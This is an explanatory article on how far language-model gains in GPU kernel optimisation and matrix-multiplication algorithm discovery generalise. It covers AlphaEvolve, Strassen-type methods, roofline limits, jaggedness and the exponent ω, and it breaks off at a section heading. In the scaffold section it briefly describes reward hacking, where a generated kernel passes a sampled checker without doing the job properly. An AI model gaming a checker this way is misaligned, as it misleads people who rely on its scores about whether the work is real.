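# Kernel optimisation and matrix-multiplication discovery by language models: how far the gains generalise

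## What are the two tasks, and what would it mean for a gain on them not to generalise?

GPU kernel optimisation means rewriting a small, low-level program so that it runs faster on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers train and run most AI systems. Matrix-multiplication discovery means finding ways to multiply two tables of numbers with fewer multiplications than known methods need. For decades, engineers and mathematicians did this work by hand or with conventional search programs. Language models now do both tasks, usually inside a larger program that tests their attempts, and some of their results beat experts' best. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, worked on both. People disagree about whether such gains generalise, and much of the disagreement comes from using "generalise" to mean different things.

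### Kernels and matrix products

Here, a kernel is a function that runs on a GPU. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes kernels as the building blocks of training and inference (running a model after training). Some kernels only add two lists of numbers, while others multiply matrices or carry out several steps of a neural network in one go. When a chatbot answers a question, its software launches a long series of kernels.

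Most of the time in that series goes to matrix multiplication because of how a language model works. The model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights, arranged in layers. A typical layer turns a list of input numbers into a list of outputs, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. The layer's weights form a matrix. When the layer handles many pieces of text at once, the inputs form a matrix too, and the layer computes the product of the two.

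Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PipeWeave*, timed Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on four Nvidia A100 chips. Matrix-multiplication kernels took 72.7% of the running time while the model read its prompt and 65% while it wrote its reply. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) reports a share above 60% during training, in both the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. Most models share a small set of kernels, as *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) points out, so one better kernel can serve many of them.

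However, an operation's share of the arithmetic can differ from its share of the running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports that in training BERT, an early language model, matrix products and similar operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to steps that do little arithmetic and mostly move numbers in and out of memory.

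### Two ways to save time

Multiplying a matrix with 8 rows and 8,192 columns by an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of weights takes 8 × 8,192 × 8,192 multiplications by the school method, or about 537 million. An Nvidia H100 chip can do these in roughly one microsecond. But the chip also has to fetch the weights from memory. The weights take up 134 million bytes at two bytes each, and transferring them takes 40 microseconds at the H100's top rate of 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Engineers call this kind of limit the roofline, meaning the best speed that a chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow for a given operation. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds for this product has a lot of room for improvement, none of which depends on reducing the number of multiplications.

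A kernel engineer tries to eliminate the 60 wasted microseconds. The new code might fetch the next block of weights while the chip is still working on the previous one, or keep intermediate results on the chip. *KernelBench*, a set of kernel-writing problems from Stanford University's Scaling Intelligence Lab, includes a problem that involves multiplying matrices, dividing the result by two, summing it and rescaling it. One language model fused the four steps into a single kernel, which ran about three times as fast as the standard code because it no longer wrote intermediate results to memory and read them back.

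Thin products like the one above are common when a model writes text. *Sangam* (2025), a chip-design proposal, attributes them to small batches: memory capacity and the need for quick replies limit how many requests a GPU can handle together. In training, the matrices are closer to square, and *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) reports that speed is generally limited by arithmetic.

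Discovering a new matrix-multiplication algorithm means finding different arithmetic that gives the same product. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. The saving compounds because each entry can itself be a block of a larger matrix, and the same method can be used to multiply the blocks. Each level of splitting cuts the number of multiplications by an eighth, so ten levels leave about a quarter of them.

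For the thin product, all this would save almost no time, since the arithmetic takes one microsecond and the memory traffic takes 40. Even with large square matrices, the extra additions and data movement reduce the saving. The Stanford group makes a similar point about network designs, some of which need fewer operations but run no faster than established designs whose kernels have been tuned for years.

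The evidence differs as well. Strassen's method is an algebraic identity, so anyone can expand the brackets and confirm that it holds for every pair of 2-by-2 matrices, on any machine. A kernel's speed-up is the measured running time of an existing program (the baseline) divided by that of the new one, and it applies only to the chip and inputs used in the measurement.

### Model, scaffold and checker

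A language model given a kernel problem produces one attempt at the code. To get better results, researchers build a scaffold, a program that prompts the model, runs its code, stores the results and selects what to try next. METR's scaffold runs eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finishes, the scaffold picks an earlier result based on its speed-up and has the model start again from there, for up to 300 attempts per problem. Researchers call the process evolutionary search when a scaffold keeps the best candidates and repeatedly prompts the model to vary them.

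The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Using the same models as the Stanford group, METR raised the average speed-up from 1.05 to 1.81, and it credits most of the difference to the scaffold and better prompts. A record kernel is therefore evidence about the model and scaffold together, and only indirectly about the model.

Both tasks depend on a checker, an automatic test that decides whether a candidate is correct and gives it a score. The checker can use exact algebra to verify a multiplication algorithm, but it has to test kernels on a sample of inputs. The Stanford benchmark runs each candidate on five sets of random inputs, all of the same size, compares the outputs with those of the reference code, and then times the candidate. A program can pass such a test without doing the job properly. Researchers use the term reward hacking for high scores that come from exploiting a flaw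 in the test.

Developers can also use the checker in training, a method usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts, the checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* explains that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can mark an answer right or wrong, and that the method is typically applied to mathematics and code. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

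When a model makes 300 attempts at a kernel inside a scaffold, the search produces only a piece of code and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training changes the weights, so it could also make the model better or worse at any other task.

### Four meanings of "it does not generalise"

Someone who says that a gain on these tasks does not generalise could be making any of four claims:

1. The product fails on other inputs or machines.
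2. The system of model plus scaffold fails on tasks that have no checker.
3. Training on the task does not improve the model's other skills.
4. A high score does not predict other scores or wider effects.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model on kernel problems with reinforcement learning and puts it in a scaffold. The model produces a kernel that computes the thin product above in 50 microseconds, compared with 100 for the baseline, a speed-up of 2.

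Suppose first that the code works well only for eight rows. When the company serves 64 users at once, the kernel is slower than the baseline, and it does not run at all on the next generation of chips. But when prompted for a 64-row version, the same system produces a good one the same afternoon. The model also plans conferences competently, the kernel training has improved its debugging, and across the industry, models with high kernel scores do well on nearly all other tasks. In this case only claim 1, that the product fails to generalise, is true. That failure is not always a drawback. The Stanford group deliberately accepts specialised kernels, because code that fits one input size can be much faster than code that must handle them all, and a company whose matrices never change size loses little by using them.

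In another case, the kernel holds up at every size and on every chip. Kernel training has made the model better at debugging and proofs, and kernel scores predict the scores on both. The company then sets the system to planning a conference. The scaffold can collect 300 plans, but it has no measurement like a kernel's running time to rank them by, and it returns a poor plan. Claim 2 is then true and the others are false. The example of event planning comes from *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk by Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, who doubts that anyone could say exactly what the reward signals for it would be. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a similar worry about law in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, where he notes that a model cannot write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on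 which are good.

Testing claim 3 requires a before-and-after comparison. If the company runs one, it may find that kernel training raised the kernel score but no other score. Even then, the kernel may run well everywhere, and the model may plan a conference well because of the rest of its training. Kernel scores may also still predict other scores across models, because companies that can afford a lot of kernel training can usually afford a lot of every other kind. A correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that training on one skill improved another within any single model, but people arguing about generalisation often treat the correlation and the improvement as the same thing.

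In the remaining case, only the prediction fails. The kernel is robust, the conference goes well and the training improved several other skills. But a buyer who ranks rival models by their scores on the kernel benchmark learns almost nothing, because one developer trained on the test problems and another allowed 300 attempts where the rest allowed one. The company's computing bill hardly falls either, because if this product takes 2% of the total running time, halving that time saves only 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes real versions of this problem. Many models may have trained on the questions later used to test them, and automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system is in practice.

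### Uneven profiles

Claim 4 is unlikely to hold for most people. Someone who writes excellent low-level code can probably also read a circuit diagram. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people, but not in AI. A model has an uneven profile when it is far stronger at some tasks than at others that look equally hard.

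In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000, so reasoning only seems hard because people are new to it. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the more cautious claim that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

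The word "jagged" dates from September 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues used it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with knowledge workers. They reported that help from AI improved workers' performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, even when the tasks belonged to the same workflow and seemed similarly difficult. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" after seeing a leading model answer incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, judges that the 2023 paper probably inspired Karpathy, who acknowledged that he might have come across it.

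Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turned the word into a number. For each task *i* they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. They cut off extreme values at a limit *C*, for instance 3:

$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

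The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these values across all *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

A model gets a *J* of zero if it beats people by the same margin at everything, or trails them by the same margin at everything. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and *J* fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and the cut-off would hide how extreme a superhuman kernel skill was. But the newer model was better at its strong task and much better at its weak one, so improvement in a model's strongest skill doesn't imply that its other skills have stood still. A model can also be uneven yet strong at everything.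 Toner thinks the unevenness may last, but says that this is compatible with AI eventually outdoing people at most or all things.

Narayanan goes further and doubts the paradox itself, arguing that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. He says researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and mostly avoid those that are hopeless for both. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the pattern look like a law of nature. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for AI until deep learning changed that around 2012. The objection also applies to kernels. People write about them because they are hard for humans, worth money and easy to score, so the attention they get is no evidence about the tasks nobody wrote up.

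The evidence that would count against calling a kernel gain narrow depends on which claim is being tested. For claim 1, it would be a speed-up that holds on input sizes, settings or machines that played no part in the tuning. For claim 2, it would be good work by the same system on tasks that only people can judge. Claim 3 would fail if, of two copies of a model that differed only in kernel training, the trained copy also did better on other tasks. METR has a result that comes close to this test. After training on 1,200 solutions to easier kernel problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o almost caught up with a stronger model on a small set of harder ones. This is evidence that the model did more than memorise, but it doesn't show improvement outside kernel work. For claim 4, the evidence would have to come from many models, with their kernel scores predicting how well they do on a list of other tasks. Whoever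 runs such a test should fix the list beforehand, since a critic who chooses the tasks afterwards can nearly always find one that the model does badly.

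## How do language models find new ways to multiply matrices?

Strassen saved a multiplication by multiplying sums of entries instead of single entries. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his seven products for 2-by-2 matrices with entries $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
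p_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & p_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
p_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})
\end{aligned}$$

The four entries of the answer are sums of these:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= p_5+p_4-p_2+p_6 & c_{12} &= p_1+p_2\\
c_{21} &= p_3+p_6 & c_{22} &= p_5+p_1-p_3+p_7
\end{aligned}$$

For example, $c_{12}$ is $p_1+p_2$, which expands to $a_{11}b_{12}-a_{11}b_{22}+a_{11}b_{22}+a_{12}b_{22}$. The middle terms cancel, leaving the school formula. However, this method needs 18 additions and subtractions, while the school method needs four.

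In every product the $a$ terms stand on the left and the $b$ terms on the right, so the method never relies on $ab$ being equal to $ba$. It therefore also works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which $ab$ and $ba$ generally differ. A 4-by-4 matrix splits into four 2-by-2 blocks, and applying the method to the blocks, then again to each product of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the school method's 64.

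To search for such methods by computer, mathematicians turn the task into an equation. For 4-by-4 matrices, imagine a three-dimensional table with 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer C. A cell holds 1 if the product of those two entries belongs in that entry of C, and 0 otherwise. This table is the tensor *T* of the matrix product. A single multiplication, such as $p_1$, has a table of its own, which depends on three short lists: how much of each entry of A goes into it (*u*), how much of each entry of B (*v*), and how much of the result goes to each entry of C (*w*). A method with *R* multiplications is a set of lists for which

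$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{ir}\,v_{jr}\,w_{kr}\quad\text{for all } i,j,k.$$

The smallest *R* that works is the tensor rank. With *R* = 48, a solver has 2,304 unknown numbers and 4,096 equations to satisfy. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is hard even for tiny matrices. For 3-by-3 matrices with integer arithmetic, the record has stood at 23 multiplications since 1976, and *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) leaves open whether 22 would be enough.

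### AlphaTensor and its rivals

DeepMind turned the equation into a one-player game and built and trained a neural network, AlphaTensor (2022), to play it. The board starts as the table *T*. On each move the player subtracts the table of one multiplication, and the game ends when every cell is zero, so fewer moves mean fewer multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) compares the task to a Rubik's Cube, which has 18 possible moves at each step. The game for 4-by-4 matrices has about 280 trillion, even when the lists may contain only zeros and ones. AlphaTensor was not a language model and could only play this game.

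AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In that system, an unwanted term that appears twice cancels out, but with ordinary numbers twice the term would remain. An identity that is exact in one number system can therefore fail in another. For ordinary 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor found nothing better than 49 multiplications.

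Within days of its publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat one of AlphaTensor's other results, cutting the count for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. They used no neural network. Their technique, flip-graph search, starts from a known method and looks for two multiplications that share a factor. It then rewrites the pair:

$$a\otimes b\otimes c+a\otimes b'\otimes c' = a\otimes(b+b')\otimes c+a\otimes b'\otimes(c'-c)$$

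Each side describes a pair of multiplications, and the two pairs have the same total effect. The program makes millions of such rewrites at random, and occasionally two multiplications become similar enough to merge into one. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the search to symmetrical methods and cut the record for 5-by-5 matrices from 97 multiplications to 93, this time for ordinary numbers as well. Their search used simple rules and made a bigger cut than any language model had made for 4-by-4 matrices.

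### AlphaEvolve's two loops

AlphaEvolve applied general-purpose language models to the same equation. The models wrote and improved a program that searches numerically for a new set of products, rather than writing down the products themselves.

That program is an optimiser of the kind that trains neural networks. It fills the lists *u*, *v* and *w* with random values and measures how far the resulting sum is from *T*. It then repeatedly adjusts all the values slightly to reduce this error. It can get stuck where every small change increases the error, even though the error is not yet zero. It also has to end on exact values, such as 1/2, because the sum must equal *T* exactly.

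Around this inner loop runs an outer one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes its steps:

1. A prompt sampler assembles a prompt for the language models.
2. Gemini Flash, a fast model, produces many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro produces fewer, better ones. Both write their ideas as code.
3. An evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. A database stores the programs, and an evolutionary rule decides which of them go into later prompts.

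People supplied the evaluator and a skeleton optimiser. Over 15 rounds of changes, the language models rewrote much of the optimiser, including the update rule, the choice of starting values, the error measure and the range of settings to try. The finished optimiser found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

The numerical search produced the arithmetic of the new method. Gemini contributed skill at tuning an optimiser, a common programming task in machine learning that was probably well covered in the models' training data. The scaffold used a score to identify which changes had helped. The result is not evidence that Gemini could work out for itself which 48 products to form, or that it was unusually good at working with tensors.

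*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's optimisers tried 54 sizes of matrix product, matching the best known multiplication count for 38, improving on it for 14 and falling short for two. For a 3-by-4 matrix times a 4-by-7 matrix, for example, the count fell from 66 to 63. The evaluator favoured optimisers that found good methods repeatedly over those that succeeded once by luck.

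Google DeepMind also gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 open problems from other parts of mathematics, most of which took only hours to set up. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. So the combination of model and scaffold carried over to new tasks, although all of them could be scored automatically.

### How new was 48?

Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve improved on the best method known "in this setting", which means multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with a method that still works when blocks replace the entries. The popular account omits these conditions and says that AlphaEvolve broke a record that had stood since Strassen's paper of 1969. People had found a better method than AlphaEvolve's in 1970, but it does not work when blocks replace the entries.

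The trick is to let entries of A and B mix in the same bracket:

$$(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)=a_1b_1+b_2a_2+a_1a_2+b_2b_1$$

If $b_2a_2$ equals $a_2b_2$, the first two terms make up a piece of the matrix product, so one multiplication replaces two. The other two terms are unwanted, but one depends only on a row of A and the other only on a column of B, so a program can compute each once and subtract it wherever it occurs. Shmuel Winograd published this idea in 1968, and it takes 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. His method works for 4-by-4 matrices of numbers, which commute, but it cannot work recursively on larger matrices because blocks do not commute.

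AlphaEvolve may not have been first even in its own setting. In a footnote, Dumas and colleagues point to an earlier announcement of a similar result.

Their own contribution was to remove the complex numbers. For any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*,

$$(UAV^{-1})(VBW^{-1})=U(AB)W^{-1}.$$

Applying any matrix-multiplication method to the altered matrices on the left and then undoing the alteration therefore gives a different method with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and two colleagues searched these variants of AlphaEvolve's method and found one with only rational coefficients. It works in any number system that allows division by two. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where the record is still AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications.

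The saving from 49 multiplications to 48 compounds when the method is applied recursively to larger matrices. A method that multiplies *k*-by-*k* matrices with *r* multiplications can multiply *n*-by-*n* matrices with about $n^{\log_k r}$. The exponent is $\log_2 7 \approx 2.807$ for Strassen's method and $\log_4 48 \approx 2.792$ for the new one. At *n* = 4,096, which takes six levels of 4-by-4 splitting, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

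Multiplications are only part of the work, however. The operation counts that Dumas and colleagues give for their program imply 315 additions and other simple steps for each 4-by-4 product, compared with 198 for two levels of Strassen's method. The totals below are for both methods applied recursively until the blocks are single numbers.

| Method | Multiplications, 4-by-4 | Other operations, 4-by-4 | Multiplications, *n* = 4,096 | All operations, *n* = 4,096 |
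|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | 48 | 68.7 billion | 137.4 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | 198 | 13.8 billion | 96.8 billion |
| 48 products, rational version | 48 | 315 | 12.2 billion | 132.5 billion |

On this count the newer method does 37% more work than Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues also give a variant that first converts the matrices to a more convenient form. This reduces the total to about 86 billion, but the same conversion reduces the total for Strassen's method to about 69 billion. The new method compares better if the splitting stops while the blocks are still large, because multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. For 3-by-3 matrices, people now try to reduce the number of additions directly. *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (2026) presents a method that keeps Laderman's 23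 multiplications from 1976 and uses 55 additions. Claude, Anthropic's model, built its search tools under the author's direction.

### The exponent, and a bound that lasted two months

The exponent ω is the smallest power of *n* that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Strassen showed that it is at most 2.807. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reports that other methods reached 2.796 in 1978 and 2.7799 in 1979, so AlphaEvolve's 2.792 was never a record for large matrices. The bound had fallen to 2.3755 by 1990, and it fell by only about 0.004 over the next 35 years.

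The better bounds come from computing many matrix products at once. If *r* multiplications are enough for *N* separate products of *m*-by-*m* matrices, then

$$N\,m^{\omega}\le r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \omega\le\frac{\log r-\log N}{\log m}.$$

Strassen's method is the case *N* = 1, *m* = 2, *r* = 7. Since 1990, researchers who set records have started from a tensor that Don Coppersmith and Winograd devised. They take a high power of it, which takes little computation, and discard parts until only separate matrix products remain. The skill lies in choosing which parts to keep, a choice encoded by a long list of probabilities. Any permissible list gives a valid bound on ω, so improving the bound had become a numerical optimisation problem whose solutions could be checked exactly.

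Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August 2026 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). Humans did most of the preparation. The team, which included three of the researchers behind the previous record, moved to a finer version of the problem, with about 7 million adjustable parameters instead of about 25,000. They reorganised the calculation to run well on GPUs and wrote an optimiser using methods from machine learning. These changes alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. The team then let AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimiser. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU, starting from the best solution its parent had found. The total reduction grew to about 0.000162, with AlphaEvolve contributing around 40% of it.

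This split depends on when the people stopped working on the problem. On 6 October 2026 Zadeh, at the company Matroid, published a bound of 2.37115924 without using AlphaEvolve. He used the same formulation, with about 213,000 parameters and a more conventional optimiser. AlphaEvolve had saved skilled people some work on a well-posed problem, but it hadn't achieved anything they couldn't achieve without it.

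Neither improvement has practical value. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent by 0.000162 would save about 0.2% of the operations if everything else stayed equal. But ω describes only how the number of operations grows as matrices get ever larger, and it ignores constant factors, which are huge for methods of this kind. Zadeh notes that we can't tell from the exponent alone how large the matrices must be before a method would become worthwhile.

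Dupont and colleagues thought that a larger improvement would probably need new mathematical ideas. They had good reason, since other researchers had proved in 2015 that a broad family of methods built on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor could never get the exponent below 2.3078. Within two months, a machine had produced new ideas of this kind.

### From 2.371 to exactly 9/4

In early October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written proofs that first brought the matrix multiplication exponent ω below 2.258 and then to at most 9/4, or 2.25. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the advance to a difficulty that Strassen met in the 1980s. Strassen had an efficient way to compute *q*-by-*q* matrix products in a two-by-two arrangement, using $(q+1)^3$ multiplications for each arrangement. If these pieces fitted together into one product of 2*q*-by-2*q*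 matrices, then $(2q)^\omega\le(q+1)^3$ would follow. They don't fit, because an index that numbers the rows in one piece numbers the columns in another. Strassen got round this with the laser method, which keeps only enough pieces to count as four separate products and so gives the weaker inequality $4q^\omega\le(q+1)^3$. With *q* = 5, this gives ω < 2.479.

OpenAI's proofs contain an argument, which Li restates as the "untwisting lemma", that the pieces can be made to fit by taking high enough powers. Applying the lemma to Strassen's old construction with *q* = 3 directly gives ω < 2.322, a better bound than any obtained from the more elaborate tensor since 1990. Li shows that the lemma follows from a lopsided version of the laser method. Specialists had therefore worked with the ingredients for decades without combining them this way.

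The proof of 9/4 is 13 pages long and gives no algorithm that anyone could run. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October release, notes that the proof yields "no competitive finite matrix size". By the end of October, Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had filled part of this gap with explicit algorithms.

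Pass's version starts from a trick with polynomials that he generalised from OpenAI's proof. Suppose one wants to multiply a polynomial *A* by each of $P_1,\dots,P_{c+1}$, using only *c* multiplications. Multiply *A* by the differences $P_j-zP_{j+1}$ instead, and add up the results:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{c}z^{j-1}A\,(P_j-zP_{j+1})=AP_1-z^{c}AP_{c+1}$$

Everything in between cancels. If *c* is large enough, the two remaining terms involve different powers of *z*, so one can read off $AP_1$ and work out the other products by subtraction. There is also a gap between the two terms, and Pass's construction fits part of one more product into it. That makes *c* + 2 results for *c* multiplications, though the polynomials going in are slightly longer. Repeating the step in many variables turns this into a Strassen-like method for matrices, whose exponent can come as close as one likes to

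$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

At *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the August record, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the field's term for methods whose constant factors are too large for them to be useful on any real computer.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) then showed that these ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no other method can either, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof is by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, it would be possible to keep shrinking a type of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI supplied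 a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. Go Check Yourself rebuilt that version from scratch for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and it passed two independent checking programs.

Many experts had expected the answer to be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had not, but he was still astonished that a machine could prove any lower bound above 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in complexity theory.

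The small cases are still open. OpenAI's theorem also gives a lower bound of $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for multiplying *n*-by-*n* matrices, but for 4-by-4 matrices the bound is only 12, so it doesn't settle whether 47 multiplications would be enough for ordinary numbers.

These proofs are much stronger evidence of general ability than AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve needed people to reduce the problem to a number that a program could minimise, but a partial proof of the untwisting lemma has no such score to guide the search. Systems from companies other than OpenAI can also do this sort of work. In *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in $n^3 / 2^{\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$ Time* (2026), which concerns matrices of true-or-false values, people chose the problem and the broad direction, and agents running on Google's Gemini 4 developed the algorithm and its proofs and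 wrote the Lean version.

### Why chips seldom use these methods

Strassen's method has been available since 1969 and has small constant factors, yet GPU software almost always multiplies matrices the standard way. One reason is that GPUs' matrix units carry out multiplications and additions together, so replacing a multiplication of single numbers with several additions makes the calculation slower.

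Replacing multiplications with additions can save time only for large blocks, and moving those blocks to and from memory takes time too. An H100 running at full speed multiplies two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in about one millisecond by the school method. One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, which saves about 0.13 milliseconds, but it requires 18 additions of 4,096-by-4,096 blocks. Each addition reads two blocks from memory and writes one, moving roughly 100 million bytes in all, so the 18 additions take about 0.54 milliseconds at the chip's top memory rate. A programmer can avoid some of this traffic by doing additions while the data is already on the chip. Without such tricks, the matrices would need more than 30,000 rows for Strassen's method to match the speed of the school method.

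Rounding is the other problem. Suppose $a_{11}=1$, $a_{12}=0$, $b_{12}=0.001$ and $b_{22}=1{,}000$. The correct value of $c_{12}$ is 0.001, which the school method gives. Strassen's method first computes $b_{12}-b_{22}=-999.999$. The 16-bit number formats common in AI keep only two or three significant digits, so the chip stores −1,000. Adding $p_2=1{,}000$ then gives zero instead of 0.001. Changing the matrices with *U*, *V* and *W*, as Dumas and colleagues did for another purpose, can reduce such errors, but they can still grow with each further level of splitting.

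AlphaEvolve's best-known practical success with matrix multiplication is a 23% faster kernel for training Gemini. The speedup came from a better way of dividing a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip, not from the 48-product method.

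## How do language models make GPU kernels faster?

In most kernel optimisation, as in AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini kernel, the programmer changes little of the mathematics and tries to keep the chip from waiting for data. Language models do the same by writing a kernel, timing it and trying again.

### What limits a kernel

A GPU holds weights and inputs in a large memory, which is slow compared with its arithmetic units. Much smaller and faster memories next to those units hold the data in use. Suppose a kernel performs *F* operations and moves *B* bytes to or from the large memory, on a chip that can do at most *P* operations and move at most *W* bytes a second. Its running time is then at least

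$$t_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{W}\right).$$

This formula expresses the roofline model. Engineers call a kernel compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is. An H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations and move roughly 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the two terms are equal at about 300 operations per byte.

Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion multiplications and additions. At two bytes per number, the kernel has to move at least 403 million bytes, so it does about 2,700 operations per byte. The arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic could take as little as 0.12 milliseconds, so the kernel is compute-bound.

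Suppose the network multiplies every entry of the result by a constant and then replaces negative entries with zero. If each step is a separate kernel, each reads 134 million bytes and writes 134 million back, which takes 80 microseconds. The arithmetic takes about one microsecond. Fusion combines the two steps into a single kernel that reads each entry once, does the same arithmetic and writes the answer, which takes 80 microseconds in total instead of 160.

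A better kernel would do both steps at the end of the matrix multiplication, before the result leaves the chip, and save all 160 microseconds. But the total time for the three steps would only fall from 1.26 to 1.10 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.15 times, because the multiplication would take as long as before.

Language models' gains have mostly followed this pattern. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that models could beat PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, on sequences of memory-bound operations that they could fuse. They rarely beat it on compute-bound operations. The comparison used PyTorch without its compiler, which does much of this fusing automatically.

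### The usual moves

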